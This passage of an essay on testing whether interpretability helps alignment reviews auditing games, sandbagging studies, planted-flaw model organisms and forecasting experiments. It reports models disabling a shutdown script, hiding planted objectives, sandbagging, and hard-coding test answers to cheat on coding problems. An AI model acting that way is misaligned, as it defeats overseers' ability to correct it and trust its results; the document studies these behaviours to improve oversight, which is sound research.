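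A better counterexample appeared later that year. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy. By measuring how training data related to these directions, they could predict which data would make the model more sycophantic before they trained it. They were using the current model's internals to predict the behavior of a future model. The prediction was short-range, because the future model was a further-trained copy of the current one and the researchers had chosen the traits themselves. Researchers can test this kind of prediction without waiting for a more advanced system to surprise them, but it doesn't show that interpretability can foresee such surprises.

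Casper had complained that more than seven years of similar hopes had brought too few successes. How much this should count against the programme depends on what its supporters expected. Suppose that a sound programme has a 10% chance of a major success each year and a misguided one has a 2% chance. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely should lower the chance that the programme is sound from 50% to about 36% after seven years without a success, and to about 15% after 20. If supporters expect no successes for decades even from a sound programme, those years aren't evidence either way. Supporters may hold that view, but they can't then cite early successes as evidence that the programme is on course.

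Lakatos never said how long a programme could go without new predictions before people should abandon it. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, scientists could not use his standard to decide what to do, since a degenerating programme may always recover. Lakatos accepted that it was reasonable for people to stay with such a programme as long as they were honest about its record, and for funders to refuse to pay for it. DeepMind's team made a similar decision when it cut back on SAEs, although nobody had shown that a better SAE would fail.

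## How to state the scientific claim so that it can be tested

The statement that interpretability helps alignment becomes testable once its supporters say what it will help people do, how much better they will do it, and by when. As an illustration, they might claim:

*By the end of 2027, investigators who can examine models' internals will forecast how those models behave in untested settings at least ten percentage points more accurately than equally well-equipped investigators who cannot.*

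A test could show that this claim is false. Before the test, the claim's supporters would also have to choose an independent judge and agree with their funders on what should happen if it fails.

### What the conditions prevent

The forecast has to come before the result because people can explain almost any behaviour once they have seen it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by the forecasts they support. In one of its cases, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 answers. One explanation was that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused most of the errors. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove most of the errors, and if the errors continued, the explanation would fail. After the renaming, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 answers.

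The claim needs a deadline, so that supporters can't keep replying that the right tool is still to come, and a stated margin, so that they can't count a trivial or lucky lead as a success. It also needs an independent judge wherever its wording is open to argument, as "reliably" and "most" are in Amodei's goal for 2027.

Without an agreed consequence, everyone can accept that the claim failed and carry on as before. A funder might promise to move a fixed share of its interpretability budget to other safety methods if the claim fails, or a company might promise to stop citing that kind of internal evidence in its risk reports. Neither would have to give up on the field, because a failed comparison is evidence only against the tools tested.

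### Why simpler methods need an equal chance

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script, shows why the comparison matters. The model ran a command to fetch each maths problem, and the researchers had warned it that fetching another would trigger a shutdown before it finished them all. Some models disabled the script even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

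The researchers began with the methods that needed the fewest resources, partly because tools for examining internals need a lot of resources on such a large model. They stopped after reading Gemini's reasoning and changing the prompt, because that was enough to show that the model was confused.

If another team had spent months tracing Gemini's circuits and reached the same diagnosis, its work would have added nothing to what a much easier method could establish. That would be true even though the team had a correct explanation and a successful prediction, which it might have presented as evidence that alignment needs interpretability.

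In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which comparing interpretability with black-box tools changes the conclusion. They planted a bias against AI regulation in a model and asked an AI investigator to work out what was wrong with it. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with either of two black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder looks like a clear win for interpretability when compared with chat alone, but it did worse than both black-box tools.

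Equal effort has to include the work of preparing each tool. One of those black-box tools gives the model raw text to continue instead of a chat message. Investigators who had to write the text themselves often ignored the tool, and across all the models they succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with ordinary chat. When a second AI wrote a wide range of texts for them, they succeeded 58% of the time. A researcher who compared a well-prepared internal tool with the version that left investigators to write their own text would mostly be measuring the difference in preparation.

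### Casper's predictions

Stephen Casper's ten predictions about Anthropic's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) met some of these conditions. He published them in advance, and most of the harder ones required SAEs to do better than other methods. The Manifold forecasting question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them in full.

Casper gave probabilities of 80–99% to three results that earlier research had already achieved, such as people finding that the inputs that activate a feature look coherent. He gave 5–25% to the other seven, which included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour at least as well as rival methods could (25%) and fixing a fault that had not appeared in the SAE's training data (5%).

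The paper achieved only the first three, which gave it the score of −0.74. If Casper's probabilities were right, such a paper would score zero on average. If the predictions were also independent, it still had about a one-in-three chance of achieving none of the seven harder things, so the score could be due to luck. Without a threshold set in advance, admirers and critics can each interpret the score to fit their own view.

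Casper also gave the verdicts himself, though someone with no stake in the dispute should have done so. In *EIS XIII* he called most of them obvious, but a reader asked whether the paper's steering demonstrations already counted as a practical task. Casper gave a good answer, which was that Anthropic had not picked the edits beforehand or compared SAEs with other ways of making them.

In October 2024, he made eight new predictions about the next big SAE paper from each of three companies. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that "next paper" depends on unimportant details, such as how much work a team decides to put into one publication. Shah recommended predicting what would happen by a particular date.

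Manifold's question did have a deadline, 26 May 2025. Its creator asked whether researchers would by then have publicly achieved at least eight of the original ten on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, and settled on no after inviting objections. But three of the ten had already happened, so a yes required five of the seven hard ones, and Casper's probabilities implied that the original paper would achieve only about one of those seven. Because the threshold was so high, the no is weak evidence about whether SAEs are useful.

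Neel Nanda set a more informative threshold in a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site. He asked whether SAEs or a similar method would succeed at a practical task and beat other methods at it within a year. In October 2024, forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper, a prominent critic, thought was too low. Nanda's team later cut back its work on SAEs after they lost to simpler detectors in the team's own experiment. A forecast doesn't commit anyone to respond this way, but researchers and funders could agree beforehand to do so.

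### What auditing games have found

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in March 2025. Teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored it. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The teams used SAEs among several other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. The same people can't play again once they know the answer.

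Anthropic has since released an open replication of the model. In January 2026 it reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, which is easier to catch than one that hides its sabotage.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set stricter rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team built five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities in tests. To win, the investigators had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that did it, and at 50% or less for every model that didn't. A referee enforced the rules and judged whether the investigators' evidence was clear enough. The investigators had 160 person-hours, then 80 more in which they could also train the models.

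The investigators judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase they wrongly flagged all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one that was. Their probes pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but false alarms made them hard to trust. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get no more than one right about 19% of the time, so five models are too few to measure skill. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer quantitative guarantees with one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round.

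AI investigators can play many more games. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour 16 times with each tool, using one extra tool at a time and ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool.

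Tools that used the models' internals helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools.

The investigator was partly responsible for the result. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test answers. An SAE revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A game therefore tests the tool and the investigator together, and a better investigator might learn more from the same tool.

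### Tests that ask for forecasts

Two other experiments come closer to the illustrative claim, because the investigators had to predict behaviour they had not seen. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and predicted the rest, either with no other help, with the model's own explanation, or with the output of one interpretability tool.

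The researchers also trained some models to give the true rule as their explanation, some to give a false one, and some to give no explanation.

| What the model had learned to explain | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best internal tool | With an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% | 72.0% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% | 74.9% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% | 74.9% |

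The best internal tool, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the decision, had its largest advantage over asking the model when the model's explanation was false. When the explanation was honest, asking the model worked at least as well. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add:

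0 ≤ *A*₁ − *A*₀ ≤ √(*I*/2)

*A*₀ is the best possible accuracy using the decisions and the explanation, and *A*₁ is the best possible accuracy when the tool's output is added. *I* measures how much that output reveals about the model's answer beyond what the investigator could already work out. If the tool only repeats what black-box methods have revealed, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve the forecasts. To improve them by ten percentage points, the tool must add at least 0.03 bits about each answer, where a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit. Because this minimum is small, the formula leaves plenty of room for better tools.

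When investigators saw three decisions instead of ten, and had no honest explanation, the best tool's lead over the decisions alone grew to about ten points. That would have just met the illustrative margin, which the lead with ten decisions would have missed. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand how much black-box evidence both sides get.

Karvonen and colleagues tested forecasts about behaviour that nobody had planted. For each of 1,294 prompt edits, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and estimated the probability that the edit would change Gemma's behaviour. It did this with and without three kinds of interpretability tool: an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in English) and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

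None of the tools helped the forecaster. Across all the settings the researchers tried, the tools changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Models from two other companies did no better as forecasters. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings also failed.

The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how one led to the other. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The forecasters could read the model's internals but couldn't steer the model, because steering would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The test therefore leaves out steering, the method Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a fair test of the science claim should find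 a way to include it.

### An illustration with 60 models

Suppose an independent group fine-tunes 60 models so that about half will misbehave in a setting that the group keeps secret until the test begins. Two teams then forecast whether each model will misbehave in that setting, without running any of the models in it. Both teams have the same amount of time, computing power and AI assistants, and both can question the models as much as they like, but only one can examine or steer the models' internals. A referee collects the forecasts, runs all 60 models in the setting and counts each team's correct forecasts.

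Only the models on which one team is right and the other is wrong help to show which team is better. Suppose there are 20 of these. If the teams are equally skilled, each of the 20 is like a coin toss, and the *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

| Only the team with internal access is right | Only the other team is right | Its lead | *p*-value | Plausible range for the true lead (95%) |
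|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models | 5 models | 17 points | 0.04 | 3 to 31 points |
| 12 models | 8 models | 7 points | 0.50 | 8 points behind to 21 ahead |

The 15–5 result would support the science claim for models and settings like these. It would be good evidence that internal access helped, but the true lead could be as small as three points rather than ten.

The 12–8 result could easily be chance, so supporters couldn't count it as a success. It wouldn't refute the claim either, because it is also compatible with a true lead of 15 points. A bigger test could refute the claim of a ten-point lead. If the teams split 100–100 on 600 models, the true lead would probably be within five points of zero.

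Sixty models may also be too few to give supporters a fair chance. If the true lead is 17 points and the teams differ on a third of the models, a test with 60 models will produce a *p*-value below 0.05 only slightly more than half the time. With about 100 models, it will do so roughly 80% of the time. The models also need to be reasonably independent, since 60 models with variations of the same few flaws would provide much less information.

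Neither result would show that a model is safe. In the 15–5 case, suppose both teams are right on 30 other models and both wrong on 10. The team with internal access is then right on 45 of the 60 models and wrong on a quarter. Even if it got all 60 right, its error rate on similar models could be as high as about 5%, and the test would provide no evidence about a new kind of flaw. A win would show that the team's methods improve forecasts on average, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether that particular model is safe.

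A tool that nobody understands could also do well on the test, because good forecasts don't require an explanation. To test understanding, the team with internal access could write an explanation of each model for outsiders, who would make the forecasts without seeing the internals. A comparison group would get the other team's explanations. If the first group did better, the explanations themselves would have helped.

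### Science that pays off late

Richard Ngo argues that nobody can foresee the best discoveries, which is also an objection to deadlines. Basic science may produce nothing for years and then have one enormous success, which a comparison of average accuracy on a set date could miss. Members of Nanda's team disagree about how much undirected research to do.

A funder doesn't have to use this test to decide whether to support open-ended research, which can have a separate budget as a long-term bet. But the people making that bet shouldn't tell policymakers that interpretability is already making models safer unless they can show it.

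Supporters can also set milestones. Leo Gao, for example, could give a date for his fully interpretable version of GPT-1, say how he will measure "fully", and let someone else check the result. Milestones would be more useful than a later deadline for the whole claim, because a forecast for 2040 won't help anyone who has to decide in 2027 which methods to trust.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

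A more serious objection is that flaws researchers plant may be unlike those that arise naturally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) had an AI investigator work out what 33 specially trained models had learned. With access to the models' internals, it did significantly better than investigators using only black-box methods. But the researchers warn that training a model on one narrow subject leaves much stronger traces than ordinary training probably would.

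The training method can change how easily tools that examine a model's internals detect a behaviour, even when the behaviour stays the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless habits in 61 models, such as mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Ease of detection still varied greatly, and the tools often did worse when the researchers mixed the habit into a realistic stage of training.

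Karvonen and colleagues suggest why planted flaws can be easier to find. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active although nobody has mentioned it. By contrast, when Gemma misdescribed the function, the cause was already in the prompt, so nothing was out of place.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues point out that their model-builders trained sandbagging in directly. A model that started sandbagging without being trained to might reason about it in writing, where investigators could read it.

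Because of these problems, a lead on one set of planted flaws isn't enough. The organisers should use several training methods and report the results for each. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking that a test model shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and has natural-looking written reasoning and activations. The organisers should also include behaviour that nobody planted, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

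Tests with known answers can't include many natural examples of the dangerous deception that worries people most, because nobody has a collection of confirmed cases. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their own task is only a proxy, because anyone with access to Gemma could check the answer by editing the prompt, whereas interpretability matters most when no other method can check it. They argue that if a tool does well on questions with known answers, people have more reason to trust it on similar questions without them. Failure on the checkable questions is a bad sign for the harder ones.

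### The two scoreboards

A critic who in 2026 called pragmatic interpretability a trap would object to using forecasts as the test. The critic describes two scoreboards. One records whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works, and the other records whether they have improved a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Researchers can do well on one without doing well on the other, and the critic expects the second to displace the first.

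The critic thinks the natural language autoencoder may fail on both. Its users can't trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description, and they can't fully trust the descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues' results partly support this. They found that the tool didn't improve forecasts, and they re-examined four published cases in which it had pointed to a cause of a model's odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, both models included the right cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool may have helped its users confirm a suspicion, but these cases are weak evidence that it reveals causes nobody would have thought of.

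Nanda's team replies that a measurable proxy task can itself test whether someone has understood the model. Its examples include Marks and colleagues' auditing game and checking predictions derived from an explanation.

The reply is right that measurement and understanding aren't opposed, but some tasks test understanding much better than others. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, where the models had learned to give no explanation, the best internal tool improved forecasts by about 5 points and a score for identifying which facts the model used by about 17. A researcher who looked only at the forecasts would have missed most of what the tool revealed. The organisers can therefore use both measures if they decide in advance to report both.

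Giving the explanations to outsiders would also expose some that only sound good. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar check on models they had trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour. These claims were often wrong, so the explanations misled stronger AI forecasters, although they helped weaker ones.
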